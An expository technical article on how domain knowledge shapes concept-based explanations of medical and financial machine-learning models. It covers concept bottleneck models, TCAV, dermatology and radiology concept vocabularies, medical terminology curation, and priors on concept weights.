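# Domain knowledge in concept-based explanations for medical and financial models

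## What a concept-based explanation is and where domain knowledge enters it

A concept-based explanation explains a machine-learning model's output in terms that specialists in the field already use. A model that examines photographs of skin works on pixels, whereas a dermatologist talks about features such as an irregular pigment network. A model that screens online orders works on data fields such as amount, time and postcode, whereas a fraud investigator talks about a suspicious delivery address. The irregular network and the suspicious address are concepts, meaning properties that a specialist can name and judge to be present or absent in a case.

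Many of the most accurate models are neural networks, whose calculations use millions of adjustable numbers that nobody can read as reasons. Concepts make it possible to describe those calculations in words. Someone chooses which concepts to use and decides which past cases show them and how they bear on the diagnosis or decision. These choices draw on domain knowledge, which is what specialists in a field know or believe, including the field's vocabulary, diagnostic criteria, rules and expected causes.

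### Raw inputs and concepts on the same case

The usual alternative to a concept-based explanation is a feature attribution, which estimates how much each raw input contributed to an output. The best-known method is SHAP, which *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) derived from game theory. SHAP splits the output for one case into a baseline (the model's average prediction) plus one number per input. Each number is the change in the expected prediction when that input's value is revealed, averaged over every order in which the inputs could be revealed. For a linear model with independent inputs, this equals the input's weight times the difference between its value and its average.

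*A Framework for Causal Concept-based Model Explanations* (2025) distinguishes concept-based explanations from attributions by their vocabulary, which consists of concepts instead of data features. An example from *Concept-based model explanations for Electronic Health Records* (2020) shows why this matters. Mincu, Baur and colleagues trained a neural network on intensive-care records to predict acute kidney injury up to 48 hours ahead, using 70,770 input fields for every hour of a patient's stay. They then ran two attribution methods for a patient who had just received antibiotics. One ranked urine output, potassium chloride and a field called "Syringe (Neonatal)" highest, although the data included only adults. The other ranked lorazepam first, followed by heart rate and vancomycin, with respiratory rate further down.

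A clinician may well notice that vancomycin is an antibiotic, that heart rate and breathing change in an infection, and that a severe infection can damage the kidneys, but the list does not show these connections. Mincu and colleagues therefore also defined an "antibiotics" concept from 18 drugs, as a stand-in for bacterial infection, and traced hour by hour how far the network's internal state moved towards it. The state moved towards the concept near the time of the kidney injury, not when the drug was recorded, so the concept was not simply tracking the prescription field. They did not recommend one kind of explanation over the other, since attributions can help show which measurements lie behind a concept.

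For images, attribution commonly takes the form of a heat map that colours the regions with most influence on the output. Storås, Dreyer and colleagues (2025) point out in *Exploring the clinical value of concept-based AI explanations in gastrointestinal disease detection* that heat maps show where these regions are but not what is there. *Dual-Scale Hybrid Concept Bottleneck Network for Explainable 3D Lung Nodule Malignancy Classification* gives an example from chest scans. A bright band on the heat map around the edge of a lung nodule could reflect spiculation (fine spikes running outwards), lobulation (rounded bulges), an irregular margin or the texture of the tissue. Radiologists treat these as different findings, but the heat map cannot distinguish them.

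Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues (2017), in *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*, measured how well people read such maps. They trained networks on pictures with captions printed in them, then removed the captions to find out whether each network had relied on the picture or the caption. Fifty online workers looked at the heat maps and rated how much the picture and the caption had each mattered to the network. They correctly identified which had mattered more 52% of the time, against 50% for guessing, and were about as confident when wrong as when right. The study tested only lay readers and two kinds of heat map, so it is weak evidence about trained radiologists. It does show that people can look at a plausible heat map and still not know whether the network used the picture or the caption.

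### Models that predict through concepts

The most direct way to get a concept-based explanation is to build the model around concepts. A concept bottleneck model has two parts. The concept detector, g, takes the raw input x and estimates whether each concept is present. The outcome predictor, f, takes those estimates and nothing else, and turns them into a diagnosis, score or decision:

output = f(g(x))

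Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020) named the design in *Concept Bottleneck Models*, but *CHOQOLATE* (2026) traces the idea to work from 2009 that recognised faces and animals by their attributes. Ordinary neural networks soon became more accurate than those early systems. By 2018 researchers had revived the idea in deep networks built for particular tasks, such as diagnosing diseases of the retina. Koh and colleagues then offered a general method for converting a modern network, which resizes one layer to have one unit per concept and trains each unit to match its concept. The definition has hardly changed since. *Are Concept Bottleneck Models Effective as Decision-Support Systems?* (Bogani, Debole and colleagues, 2026) uses the same two parts, with a linear f.

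A small example shows how the parts fit together. Lucieri, Malik and colleagues (2020), in *On Interpretability of Deep Learning based Skin Lesion Classifiers*, give the standard dermatological definitions. A pigment network is a grid of connected pigmented lines, and it counts as atypical, or irregular, when the lines vary in colour, thickness and spacing. Streaks are extensions that radiate from a lesion, and they are a clue to melanoma when they are brown-black and unevenly spread along its edge. Suppose a model uses only these two concepts, each scored 1 if present and 0 if absent, with this outcome predictor (the weights are invented for illustration and come from no clinical data):

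log-odds of melanoma = −2 + 1.5 × (streaks) + 1.2 × (irregular network)

The log-odds convert to a probability by the formula 1 / (1 + e^(−log-odds)). There are only four possible cases:

| Streaks | Irregular network | Log-odds | Probability of melanoma |
|---|---|---|---|
| absent | absent | −2.0 | 0.12 |
| absent | present | −0.8 | 0.31 |
| present | absent | −0.5 | 0.38 |
| present | present | 0.7 | 0.67 |

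If a lesion has both an irregular network and streaks but the detector misses the streaks, the model returns 0.31. The dermatologist sees the two concept values next to the picture, notices the mistake and changes "streaks" from absent to present. The outcome predictor runs again on the corrected values and returns 0.67. When a person corrects a detected concept and the model recomputes its output, this is called an intervention. A heat map might have highlighted the lesion's edge, but it would not have shown the dermatologist that the model had missed the streaks there.

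The table describes f completely. Everything hard to understand is now in g, which is still a neural network, and a concept bottleneck model does not explain how g produced "streaks: absent".

An intervention also changes only the model's value for a concept, not the patient. Koh and colleagues imagine a model that grades arthritis partly by swelling. Swelling accompanies arthritis but does not cause it, so reducing the swelling in the knee would not change the arthritis, even though correcting the model's value for swelling can make the grade more accurate. The statement "if the swelling were absent, the grade would be lower" therefore holds only for the model.

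Training such a model requires cases that include the input, the concept labels (recorded judgments of whether each concept is present or absent) and the outcome. Koh and colleagues compared three ways to use these data.

- *Independent* training fits g to the concept labels and f to the outcomes separately. While f learns, it works from the recorded labels. In use it has to work from g's estimates, which contain errors it never met in training.
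- *Sequential* training fits g first and then trains f on g's estimates, so f can learn to give less weight to a concept that g detects badly.
- *Joint* training fits both at once, by minimising the error on the outcome plus λ times the error on the concepts. The number λ sets how much the concepts matter. As it falls towards zero the model turns into an ordinary network, and as it grows very large the result approaches sequential training.

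Joint training lets the model adjust how it represents a concept to make its predictions more accurate. This can encourage leakage, where a concept's numerical value carries information about the outcome that is not part of the concept's meaning.

### The knee X-ray study

Koh and colleagues tried all three on knee X-rays from the Osteoarthritis Initiative, a long-running study of people with knee arthritis or at risk of it. The data covered 4,172 patients and 36,369 observations, each of one knee at one visit. The task was to predict the Kellgren-Lawrence grade, the standard X-ray measure of severity, which they compressed to a scale from 0 to 3.

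The study's radiologists had recorded 18 other features, and the models used ten of them. Four were bone spurs and four were sclerosis (hardened bone), each at the inner and outer sides of the thigh bone and shin bone. The other two were narrowing of the joint space on the inner and outer sides. Cysts, calcified cartilage and worn-away bone were left out because at least 95% of the training images showed none. The networks could not learn them from so few examples, and including them made the predicted grade less accurate.

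Using the ten concepts did not reduce accuracy. The typical error (root mean square error, in grades) was 0.418 for sequential and joint training and 0.435 for independent training, against 0.441 for a standard network that predicted the grade directly from the image. These differences are tiny on a scale of three grades. But the sequential model needed only about a quarter of the training cases to match the standard network, though each of those cases came with ten extra labels.

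The concept models were less accurate than the standard network at identifying 200 bird species from photographs. Using 112 concepts such as wing colour, they got between 20% and 24% wrong, compared with 17.5% for the standard network. But they were more accurate than the standard network when Koh and colleagues pasted each species onto one kind of background for training and another for testing. The concept models then got 48% to 50% wrong and the standard network 63%, apparently because the standard network had relied more on the background.

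Koh and colleagues intervened on the knee models by replacing the detected concepts with the recorded ones, starting with those that had helped most on separate validation data. Correcting just two concepts cut the error substantially, from above 0.4 to about 0.3. The corrections came from the dataset, not from a radiologist using the model, and for every concept except joint-space narrowing they were a single reader's judgment. The result therefore measures the benefit of corrections when the person making them agrees with the dataset. Koh and colleagues acknowledge that a claim about real radiologists would need studies with people.

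The training method also affected how the models responded to correction. The independent model was slightly worse than the others without correction but the best once all ten concepts had been replaced, which makes sense because its f had learned from recorded labels. In a joint model with λ set at only 0.01, putting in the correct concepts made the predictions slightly worse, so a good score on the outcome does not guarantee that a model will respond sensibly to correction.

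### Testing a finished model for a concept

A concept bottleneck model needs its concepts before training starts. Hospitals and banks may already have a model that works, and may not want to rebuild it. For that situation Kim and colleagues devised TCAV, short for testing with concept activation vectors, which looks for a concept inside a model that someone trained without it. It has four steps:

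1. Collect examples that show the concept (say, images with irregular streaks) and a set of random examples. A few dozen can be enough.
2. Run both sets through the network and record the activations, the internal values at some chosen layer. Fit a linear classifier that separates the two sets. The direction perpendicular to its boundary, pointing towards the concept examples, is the concept activation vector.
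3. For each case of a given class, such as melanoma, compute whether a small step along that vector raises or lowers the network's score for the class. In mathematical terms this is the directional derivative of the score. The TCAV score is the share of cases in which it is positive.
4. Repeat with many different random sets, typically 500 times, and keep the concept only if its scores differ reliably from 0.5. Without this check even a meaningless collection of images would yield a vector and a score.

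The TCAV score depends on the direction of the concept's effect in each case but not on its size, so a score of 1 means that the concept pushes towards the class in every case, however weakly.

Lucieri and colleagues applied the method to a skin-lesion network that a Brazilian laboratory had built for a competition. Irregular streaks and atypical pigment networks pushed its output towards melanoma, while regular streaks and typical pigment networks pushed it towards a harmless mole, which agrees with dermatology textbooks. Kim and colleagues, however, found a conflict with medical knowledge in a model that graded diabetic eye disease. A type of aneurysm that is a sign of a more advanced grade had a fairly high score for the mild grade, and the model often mistook mild disease for moderate. The doctor they consulted wanted the model to give the aneurysms less weight.

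TCAV does not let her do this. Koh and colleagues' main objection to explaining a finished model is that, even with a direction that tracks a concept, it is unclear how to change that concept alone. The direction may also track the concept poorly. When they used linear classifiers to look for the ten concepts in their standard knee network, the average error was 0.68, compared with 0.53 for the bottleneck models. *Concept Activation Regions*, by Crabbé and van der Schaar, explains why this might happen. A network trained to tell tigers, lions, cows and zebras apart need not put the two striped animals on the same side of a straight boundary, so "striped" may correspond to two separate clusters rather than a single direction. They also defend testing for concepts after training, because nobody can list the right concepts beforehand in a field where little is known. A failed test is weak evidence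 that a concept is absent. Mincu and colleagues found no reliable vector for patients' sex in their kidney model, but warned that the model might still encode it.

### Three places where domain knowledge enters

Domain knowledge first enters through the vocabulary, the list of concepts a model or explanation may use. For *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances trust and confidence in diagnosing melanoma* (2023), researchers compiled a list of typical features of melanomas and moles from several published sources and revised it with feedback from practising dermatologists. A panel of board-certified dermatologists approved the German version, and specialists checked the English translation twice. Experts do not always decide the final list. In the knee study, a rule about rare features removed eight concepts that radiologists had thought worth recording.

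Next, someone has to label the concepts in individual cases. This step usually takes the most work, and it also introduces unstated assumptions. The Osteoarthritis Initiative recorded most of its features only for people who had reached a certain grade of arthritis in at least one knee, so Koh and colleagues, following earlier work, entered "absent" for everyone else. In TCAV, labelling means choosing examples of a concept. To represent kidney damage from anti-inflammatory drugs, Mincu and colleagues chose patients who had normal kidneys, then received such a drug, then suffered a kidney injury. They could not determine from the records whether the drug caused the injury.

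Models that link images and text can match a picture against the name of a concept, which *CHOQOLATE* describes as a way to avoid labelling each case. In cancer imaging, this does not yet look like a substitute for radiologists. *Less Annotation, More Interpretation* (2026) tested the method on mammograms and lung scans, where it scored around 0.50 for recognising concepts. The score is the area under the ROC curve, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Building prior knowledge into a bottleneck model worked better. With concept labels for only 10% of cases, it raised the score from 0.619 to 0.741 for breast masses and from 0.597 to 0.642 for lung nodules. Domain knowledge can evidently replace some labels, though a score of 0.642 is still poor.

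The last place domain knowledge enters is the links from concepts to outcome. In the invented melanoma model these are the weights 1.5 and 1.2, and a dermatologist would object if either were negative. Developers can let f learn its links from data, as Koh and colleagues did, or restrict them. According to *Explainability and Trust in Deep Learning for Cancer Imaging*, f typically has a linear or monotonic form, where monotonic means that more of a concept always moves the output in the same direction. Developers can also add written rules. *Vision-Language Models Encode Clinical Guidelines for Concept-Based Medical Reasoning* (2026) describes a system that combines detected concepts with clinical guidelines to explain how particular combinations change the risk. The knee study was an easy case because radiologists use the same features to assign the grade, so the link between bone spurs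 and severity is close to a definition. Few outcomes outside medicine have such a definition.

A payment model requires the same decisions. An analyst proposes "suspicious delivery address" as a concept, someone marks the past orders that had one, and a person or an algorithm determines how much it should raise the estimated risk of fraud. If one of these decisions is wrong, the other two still look sound.

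### The argument for concept-based explanations

The case for giving such explanations to doctors, investigators and lenders can be set out as four premises:

1. The concept set is correct and sufficient for the decision.
2. The model means by each concept what the expert means by it.
3. The model's output rests on the concepts.
4. Seeing the concepts helps the expert decide better.

The opening premise requires a concept set that people can understand and that is sufficient for the task, but a set can meet one requirement without the other. *Caption Bottleneck Models* (2026) describes the practical difficulty as finding a vocabulary that meets both. The two-concept melanoma model is easy to understand, but it gives a probability of 0.12 to any melanoma that has neither streaks nor an irregular network, whatever else is in the picture, because f receives only those two concepts.

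A model can give correct answers even when its concepts don't mean what their names suggest. *Foundations of Interpretable Models* (2025) illustrates this with a model whose concepts have Latin names. Its "unum" (one) corresponds to zero and its "nulla" (none) to one, but the outputs are correct because a later step compensates for the swap. Someone who saw only the outputs would never notice, and correcting "nulla" to match its name would make the answer worse.

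In a bottleneck model, f receives only concept values, so the output depends on the concepts as long as those values carry the concepts and nothing more. Leakage would violate this condition. A finished model without this design offers no such assurance, so its dependence on the concepts has to be measured, as TCAV attempts to do.

The final premise is about people, and it could fail even if the model were faultless. According to Bogani and colleagues, supporters expect users to notice concepts that the model has wrongly detected or missed, see how much a prediction depends on each concept, and so rely on the model when that is warranted and overrule it when it is not. In the melanoma example, the outcome depended on the dermatologist noticing the word "absent", checking the lesion again, and trusting what she saw.

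## How medical concepts are chosen

A concept bottleneck model can use only the concepts in its set, and whether that set is correct and sufficient depends on where the concepts came from. Some developers of medical models have taken concepts from diagnostic checklists, lists that specialists wrote for the purpose, and coded medical vocabularies. Others have extracted them from trained networks or had a program propose candidates for an expert to pick from. These sources differ in who chooses the concepts, how much work it takes, and what tends to get left out.

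### Diagnostic checklists

Some medical fields already have a short list of concepts. Dermatologists can use the seven-point checklist when they examine a mole through a dermatoscope, a magnifier with its own light. *TFormer* (2022) lists the seven items as pigment network, pigmentation, blue-whitish veil, vascular structures, streaks, dots and globules, and regression structures (signs that part of the lesion has faded).

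The checklist's developers took seven criteria that specialists already used, calculated how strongly each was associated with melanoma in 57 melanomas and 139 atypical non-melanoma lesions, and used the results to build a score from major and minor criteria. Across all 342 lesions in the study, the checklist identified 95% of melanomas, compared with 91% for pattern analysis, the fuller method that it simplifies. But it also wrongly flagged 25% of the other lesions, compared with 10% for pattern analysis. The checklist is easy to learn, but it probably omits some of what experts use to recognise a harmless lesion.

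Kawahara, Daneshvar and colleagues (2018), one of whom had led the development of the seven-point checklist, presented a dataset based on it in *7-Point Checklist and Skin Lesion Classification using Multi-Task Multi-Modal Neural Nets*. Researchers now call the dataset Derm7pt. It has 1,011 cases, each with a dermatoscope image, an ordinary photograph, a diagnosis and a label for each of the seven criteria. A developer who uses it gets concepts with a tested link to melanoma without having to choose them.

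One drawback is that the concepts suit only one question, which is how to tell melanomas from moles. *A Novel Perspective for Multi-modal Multi-label Skin Lesion Classification* (2024) lists 575 moles and 252 melanomas among the cases, but only 42 basal cell carcinomas, the most common skin cancer. The checklist was not designed to describe eczema or an infection.

### A vocabulary for a whole specialty

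Daneshjou, Yuksekgonul and colleagues (2023), in *SkinCon*, wanted concepts that would work for many skin diseases, and images that included dark skin, which Derm7pt lacks. Two dermatologists, with five and six years of experience, wrote the list before they looked at the images. They consulted a standard textbook and picked terms for the most common shapes, sizes, textures and colours, and both had to approve every term. (A system called KnoBo draws its concepts from textbooks more directly.)

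The 48 resulting terms describe what a lesion looks like without implying a diagnosis. A plaque, for example, is a raised area more than 1 cm across but less than 1 cm high, and a nodule is at least 1 cm high.

Labelling the images took far more work than choosing the concepts. One dermatologist labelled 3,230 images from online atlases and 656 from a second collection. Another checked a tenth of the atlas images and accepted 97.6% of the labels. Two more labelled a larger sample from scratch and agreed with the original labels 94% of the time. If that figure counts agreement on absent concepts, it is hard to interpret, because the checked images had only about three of the 48 concepts each, and someone who marked none would have agreed about 93% of the time.

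The dermatologists chose the terms before seeing the images, so they could not tailor the list to the dataset, and many of the terms turned out to be rare in it. Erythema (redness) appears in 2,139 of the atlas images, while "blue" and "burrow" appear in five each. Daneshjou and colleagues found that about 50 images were enough to train a reliable classifier for a concept. Only 22 terms had that many, so they left the other 26 out of their experiments. The knee study also dropped features that were rare in its X-rays.

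The patients also affect which terms are rare. *Multi-Dataset Diagnostic Utility of Clinical Visual Concepts in AI Systems for Dermatology* (Wermelinger, Lionetti and colleagues, 2026) describes a dataset from clinics in South India that uses almost the same list. The dataset adds terms such as striae (stretch marks) and nail abnormalities, but none of its images shows a blue or warty lesion.

Even when dermatologists choose sensible concepts, a model can learn links from them that could mislead. Daneshjou and colleagues used the 22 common concepts to convert an existing skin-cancer network into a bottleneck model. On the second image collection, this raised the area under the ROC curve (AUC) from 0.595 to 0.639, which is still poor. Most of the learned weights agreed with textbook knowledge. For example, ulcers and visible small blood vessels pushed the output towards cancer. "Scar", however,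 pushed it towards "benign". Scars accompany many harmless conditions, but a skin cancer can also return beside the scar from an earlier operation, and a few rare cancers look like scars. Daneshjou and colleagues think that their images included too few such cases.

### One radiologist's list for chest X-rays

A specialist can also write a list for a single model. Rafferty, Ramaesh and Rajan (2025), in *Explainability Through Human-Centric Design for XAI in Lung Cancer Detection*, asked a consultant radiologist which phrases in X-ray reports point to each of six labels: healthy, lung cancer, pneumonia, pneumothorax (air around the lung), pleural effusion (fluid around the lung) and cardiomegaly (an enlarged heart). This took the radiologist about 20 minutes. Grouping phrases with the same meaning gave 17 concepts. The five for lung cancer were mass, nodule, irregular hilum (the place where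 airways and vessels enter the lung), adenopathy (enlarged lymph nodes) and irregular parenchyma (lung tissue).

Labelling also took little effort, because the dataset pairs each X-ray with a radiologist's written report. A program searched the reports for the listed phrases, ignored negative mentions and recorded each concept as present or absent. Rafferty and colleagues then trained the concept detector and the outcome predictor independently on a dataset of 35,893 X-rays and reports. Their model, XpertXAI, presents its two highest-scoring concepts as the explanation. For one X-ray with a cancerous mass at the hilum, these were "mass" and "irregular hilum".

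Some other concepts explain much less. "Enlarged heart" is what cardiomegaly means, and "effusion" is one of the concepts for pleural effusion. A doctor learns nothing from hearing that a patient has cardiomegaly because the heart is enlarged. The method also treats a finding as absent whenever the original report failed to mention it.

Rafferty and colleagues compared XpertXAI with five other methods. Three of them (LIME, SHAP and Grad-CAM) produced heat maps for a standard network. The other two were CXR-LLaVA, a language model that writes reports about X-rays, and XCBs, a bottleneck model that learns its concepts from reports without an expert. A radiologist with more than ten years' experience scored every explanation from 0 (clinically irrelevant) to 3 (fully relevant) for 60 X-rays, 40 with cancer and 20 healthy.

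The heat maps mostly scored 0 and often highlighted clear lung or areas outside the lungs. CXR-LLaVA did fairly well on healthy scans but often missed small nodules and masses. XCBs often scored 2 or 3 on the cancers but reported false findings on healthy scans. XpertXAI scored 3 on every healthy scan and most of the cancers. The radiologist's only complaint about it was that it sometimes confused masses with nodules.

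The scores are encouraging but thin evidence. They come from one radiologist, who may well have written the concept list. Full marks on the healthy scans are also fairly easy to get when "unremarkable" is an available concept.

A larger test used 3,590 X-rays and counted how many of the concepts in each written report also appeared in the explanation:

| Method | Share of the report's concepts that it found | Share of its concepts that were correct |
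|---|---|---|
| XpertXAI | 88% | 77% |
| XCBs | 85% | 59% |
| CXR-LLaVA | 42% | 71% |

Rafferty and colleagues also report combined F1 scores, which give the same ranking, but several are higher than these percentages allow. The test favours XpertXAI because it scores every method against the radiologist's list, which only XpertXAI had learned to predict. XCBs also had more chances to be wrong, because it produced five concepts per X-ray and XpertXAI produced two.

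XpertXAI was also the most accurate at the diagnosis, but only when its outcome predictor was a decision tree. With a small neural network as the predictor, it had lower precision and recall than XCBs. So the expert's concepts helped only with a suitable predictor.

### Medical terminologies

In written notes and patient records, one condition can appear under dozens of names. Someone has to decide which of them count as evidence for the concept, as Mincu and colleagues did when they picked 18 drugs to represent "antibiotics". The usual source of these names is the Unified Medical Language System (UMLS), which combines more than 180 medical vocabularies and has over four million entries, each with its own code. If the list of codes for a condition leaves one out, patients recorded under that code will appear not to have the condition.

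In *CUICurate*, Blake, Novak and colleagues (2026) measured how much a manual search can miss. Two clinicians browsed the UMLS for codes that indicate each of five conditions, and a third settled their disagreements. For comparison, Blake and colleagues pooled the results of several automatic searches, and two clinicians judged every candidate independently before agreeing on a reference set.

| Condition | Codes found by browsing | Codes in the reference set | Clinicians' agreement | Kappa |
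|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chronic heart failure | 98 | 163 | 82.3% | 0.35 |
| Fluid overload | 30 | 321 | 90.2% | 0.54 |
| Ischaemic stroke | 130 | 675 | 93.9% | 0.87 |
| Weak pumping of the left ventricle | 55 | 287 | 94.5% | 0.76 |
| Poor mobility | 92 | 655 | 73.7% | 0.39 |

Kappa measures agreement beyond chance, where 0 is chance-level agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. For heart failure, two people accepting codes at random, but as often as these clinicians did, would have agreed about 73% of the time, so the clinicians' 82.3% agreement was only about 9 percentage points above chance.

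Some missing codes matter more than others. The clinicians classed codes as definitive if they clearly indicate the condition and as context-dependent if a reader would need more information. Only 23 of the 321 reference codes for fluid overload were definitive, and the browsed list had 15 definitive codes, so it mainly lacked context-dependent ones. The gap was far more serious for poor mobility, where the browsed list had 28 definitive codes and the reference set had 355.

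Blake and colleagues' tool, CUICurate, automates the search. It retrieves vocabulary entries close in meaning to a description of the condition and follows links between entries to find related ones. A language model then discards irrelevant entries and sorts the rest into definitive and context-dependent. With GPT-5, the tool outperformed manual browsing for all five conditions and kept at least 95% of the definitive codes. Many of the codes it missed did not occur in a sample of 10,000 hospital notes.

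The comparison somewhat favors the tool. The reference set came from the same kinds of search the tool uses, so a code that all those searches missed does not count as an error. Blake and colleagues also judged the language model only on codes that the search had already found.

Even so, this is a useful example of clinicians checking a language model's choices. GPT-5 only had to select from existing codes, which is easier than writing concepts. The low kappa values for heart failure and poor mobility suggest that two clinicians vetting the same machine-made list may approve rather different versions of it.

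### Concepts found inside a trained model

A network trained to diagnose skin lesions has already learned features that help it do so. De Santis, Tong and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Concept Bottleneck Models from Mechanistic Explanations*, extract these features first and name them afterwards:

1. They train a sparse autoencoder, a small network that learns to reconstruct the original network's activations from a set of features. A penalty keeps most features at zero for any one image, which encourages each feature to respond to one recognisable thing.
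2. For each feature, they show GPT-4.1 ten images that activate it strongly, with the relevant regions highlighted, and ten that do not activate it. GPT-4.1 suggests a name.
3. GPT-4.1 then marks the named concept as present or absent in up to 1,000 images.
4. They train a concept detector on those labels and a linear outcome predictor on the detector's estimates.

De Santis and colleagues treat a feature's name as only a hypothesis about what the feature responds to, so the value the autoencoder already gives for that feature may not measure what the name describes. Training a new detector on the labels from step 3 ties the concept to the name's meaning, at least as GPT-4.1 interprets it.

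De Santis and colleagues ran one of their three tests on a public collection of about 10,000 dermatoscope images in seven classes. The procedure produced 73 concepts, which cost about $0.16 each to name and label, or less than $12 in total. When they limited the model so that, on average, five concepts accounted for at least 95% of a prediction, it classified 72.8% of images correctly, compared with 79.4% for the original network.

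Two competing methods that took their concepts from lists written by language models reached 61.4% and 64.6% under the same limit. Those lists often included concepts that can't be seen in a picture, such as "warm to the touch".

No step in this procedure requires approval from someone with medical training. The procedure selects features by their usefulness for prediction, and GPT-4.1 supplies the names and labels. De Santis and colleagues found that the few concepts linked to dermatofibroma, a harmless skin growth, looked reasonable in light of the dermatological literature. Some of those linked to ordinary moles were puzzling descriptions of skin tone. The researchers suspect that the highlighting had marked the skin around the mole and that GPT-4.1 overinterpreted it.

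The new detectors matched GPT-4.1's labels fairly well, with an average AUC of 0.81. Since those labels may be wrong, this shows that the concepts are consistent, not that they are medically correct. The approach also cannot recover a sign that the original network never learned, for example because it was rare in the training images.

### Machine proposals and an expert's choice

Brown, Havasi and Doshi-Velez (2022), in *Diverse Concept Proposals for Concept Bottleneck Models*, let a program search for predictive concepts but leave the final choice to a person, because several concept sets may predict an outcome equally well and only some of them will make sense to a specialist. The program samples many possible bottleneck models that fit the data, discards the inaccurate ones and keeps a few that differ from one another as much as possible. An expert can then pick a whole concept set or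 a single concept. If the expert picks a single concept, the program can search again for others that go well with it.

Brown and colleagues first tried this on artificial data with seven correct combinations of concepts. The best versions of the method found six of them in 20 proposals. They then used intensive-care records with five vital signs measured at 2,252 points in time. They defined one concept in advance for each vital sign, which was whether it had crossed a danger threshold. They counted a patient as needing urgent attention if at least two vital signs had crossed their thresholds.

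Every version of the method recovered four of the five concepts within 20 proposals and missed blood pressure. With respiratory rate fixed in advance, as if an expert had picked it, the method found only one or two of the remaining four.

This was an easy test because each concept depended on a single input and the outcome was defined by the concepts. Real clinical concepts are rarely this simple. No expert took part. Instead, a program counted a proposal as correct if it matched a predefined concept closely enough.

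The missing blood pressure also points to a weakness in having experts choose from a list of proposed concepts. An expert can easily reject a concept that makes no sense, but nothing prompts them to notice that an important one is missing.

### Familiar concepts and predictive concepts

The reasons for using concepts that clinicians already know are mostly practical. A radiologist who reads "nodule" can look for one and correct the model if it isn't there. This only works if the radiologist and the model's developers agree on what a nodule is. Established terms usually come with a definition, unlike features newly named by a language model such as GPT-4.1.

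De Santis and colleagues argue against relying only on concepts fixed in advance. Such concepts may not contain enough information for the task, or the available images may not be good enough to learn them from. Some models also match or exceed human experts, so people could learn from them. De Santis and colleagues cite researchers who extracted concepts from the chess program AlphaZero and taught them to grandmasters. Developers who use only concepts that specialists already have give up the chance of a similar discovery in medicine.

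Wermelinger and colleagues provide some evidence on how much accuracy a model loses by relying on familiar concepts. They combined four skin datasets into 20,411 records, described each record with SkinCon's 48 terms, and predicted which of nine broad disease groups it belonged to. A classifier that used only the concepts reached an AUC of 0.856, while one that used features from an image network reached 0.891. Their average precision scores were 0.324 and 0.376, respectively, on a stricter measure where guessing would score 0.11.

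The loss is modest, but a working bottleneck model would probably lose more. The concepts in this study came from people's labels and written descriptions, whereas a real model has to detect them in the image and will make mistakes. Even better classifiers could not separate every case, because some patients with different diseases have identical recorded concepts. A classifier that Wermelinger and colleagues deliberately overfitted to the validation records reached an average precision of only 0.557.

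They also tested how many of the 48 terms the predictions needed. They could remove eight without a significant loss of average precision, or 18 without a significant loss of AUC. A shorter list would take less work to label and be easier to read, but the 18 removed concepts are not necessarily useless. A concept can look dispensable because others carry the same information, and chance may determine which of them the procedure drops first. The task was also coarse, with 74% of records in a single group, inflammatory disease. A dermatologist distinguishing between inflammatory diseases may need terms that made no difference here.

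None of these studies compares a good expert list with discovered features on equal terms. De Santis and colleagues outperformed lists written by language models, not by dermatologists. Rafferty and colleagues outperformed a model that learned its own concepts, but with only one of the three outcome predictors they tried. For now, familiar terms look like the better starting point, because clinicians can check them and the measured loss of accuracy is small. Brown and colleagues show with artificial data that choosing familiar terms need not reduce accuracy when several sets of concepts predict equally well. When a discovered feature does predict better than the established terms, a specialist should look at the images that activate it before anyone gives it a medical name.

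## Teaching a model how medical concepts bear on a diagnosis

After developers choose a set of concepts, the outcome predictor needs a weight for each one. It usually learns these weights from past cases, which works well as long as future cases resemble them. This can fail under distribution shift, when the data a model is used on differs from its training data, for example because another hospital has different scanners. Some researchers therefore use domain knowledge a second time, to specify which concepts should matter to the predictor and whether each one should make a diagnosis more or less likely.

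### How training data can give the wrong weights

A shortcut is a feature that predicts the outcome in the training data but not in later use. Wang, Jabbour and colleagues (2022), in *Learning Concept Credible Models for Mitigating Shortcuts*, give an example with knee X-rays. Suppose people who have trouble walking are more likely to be X-rayed on a mobile scanner. A model can then predict severe arthritis partly from traces the scanner leaves in the image, and its predictions go wrong when the scanner changes.

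Collecting more of the same data doesn't help if the shortcut always accompanies a real sign of disease. Let C be a known concept such as bone spurs, U a relevant finding that nobody has named, and S the scanner. The true severity is C + U, but S equals C in every training case. The following formula then fits the training data perfectly, whatever the value of t:

prediction = (1 − t) × C + U + t × S

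With t = 0 the model ignores the scanner, and with t = 1 it ignores the bone spurs. A common default is to choose the solution with the smallest weights, which gives t = 0.5. If a patient with C = 1 and U = 0 is then X-rayed on a different scanner (S = 0), the model predicts 0.5 instead of 1. Only someone who knows that scanners don't cause arthritis can tell which value of t is right.

Concept bottleneck models can have this problem too, because a concept can itself be a shortcut. *Hoeffding Concept Bottleneck Models with Applications to Overhead Images* (2026) describes a test with ordinary photographs in which most beds in the training images appeared with cats. Removing "cat" from a linear bottleneck model's concepts reduced its accuracy on beds to zero. A detector can also pick up traces of the scanner while estimating a legitimate concept, and those traces then affect the diagnosis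 even if the concept's weight is sensible.

### A prior on the direction of each weight

Yang, Gandhi and colleagues (2024), in *A Textbook Remedy for Domain Shifts*, developed a method called KnoBo, short for knowledge-enhanced bottlenecks. It takes both the concepts and their expected effects from outside the training data:

1. A program searches medical documents, by default 5.5 million PubMed articles, for the names of the diagnoses. GPT-4 turns the passages into yes-or-no questions such as "Is there ground-glass opacity?" (a hazy area in the lung), and each question becomes a new search. The final set has 150 concepts.
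2. For each concept, a language model reads 2,000 image reports and marks whether the concept is present. These labels train the concept detector. The skin images had no reports, so GPT-4V wrote them.
3. A language model assigns +1 or −1 to each pair of concept and diagnosis, according to whether the concept should count for or against the diagnosis.
4. A linear outcome predictor learns its weights from the diagnoses, with an added penalty for departing from these signs.

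For a weight w with expected sign s, the penalty is |tanh(w) − s|, averaged over all weights. Tanh squeezes any number into the range −1 to 1. In the invented melanoma model, streaks had a weight of 1.5 and an expected sign of +1, so the penalty would be about 0.1. If the training data led to a weight of −0.5 instead, the penalty would be about 1.5. The model can still learn a weight with the wrong sign, but only if this improves the fit enough to outweigh the penalty. The prior has no value for "irrelevant", so it pushes even a useless concept's weight in one direction.

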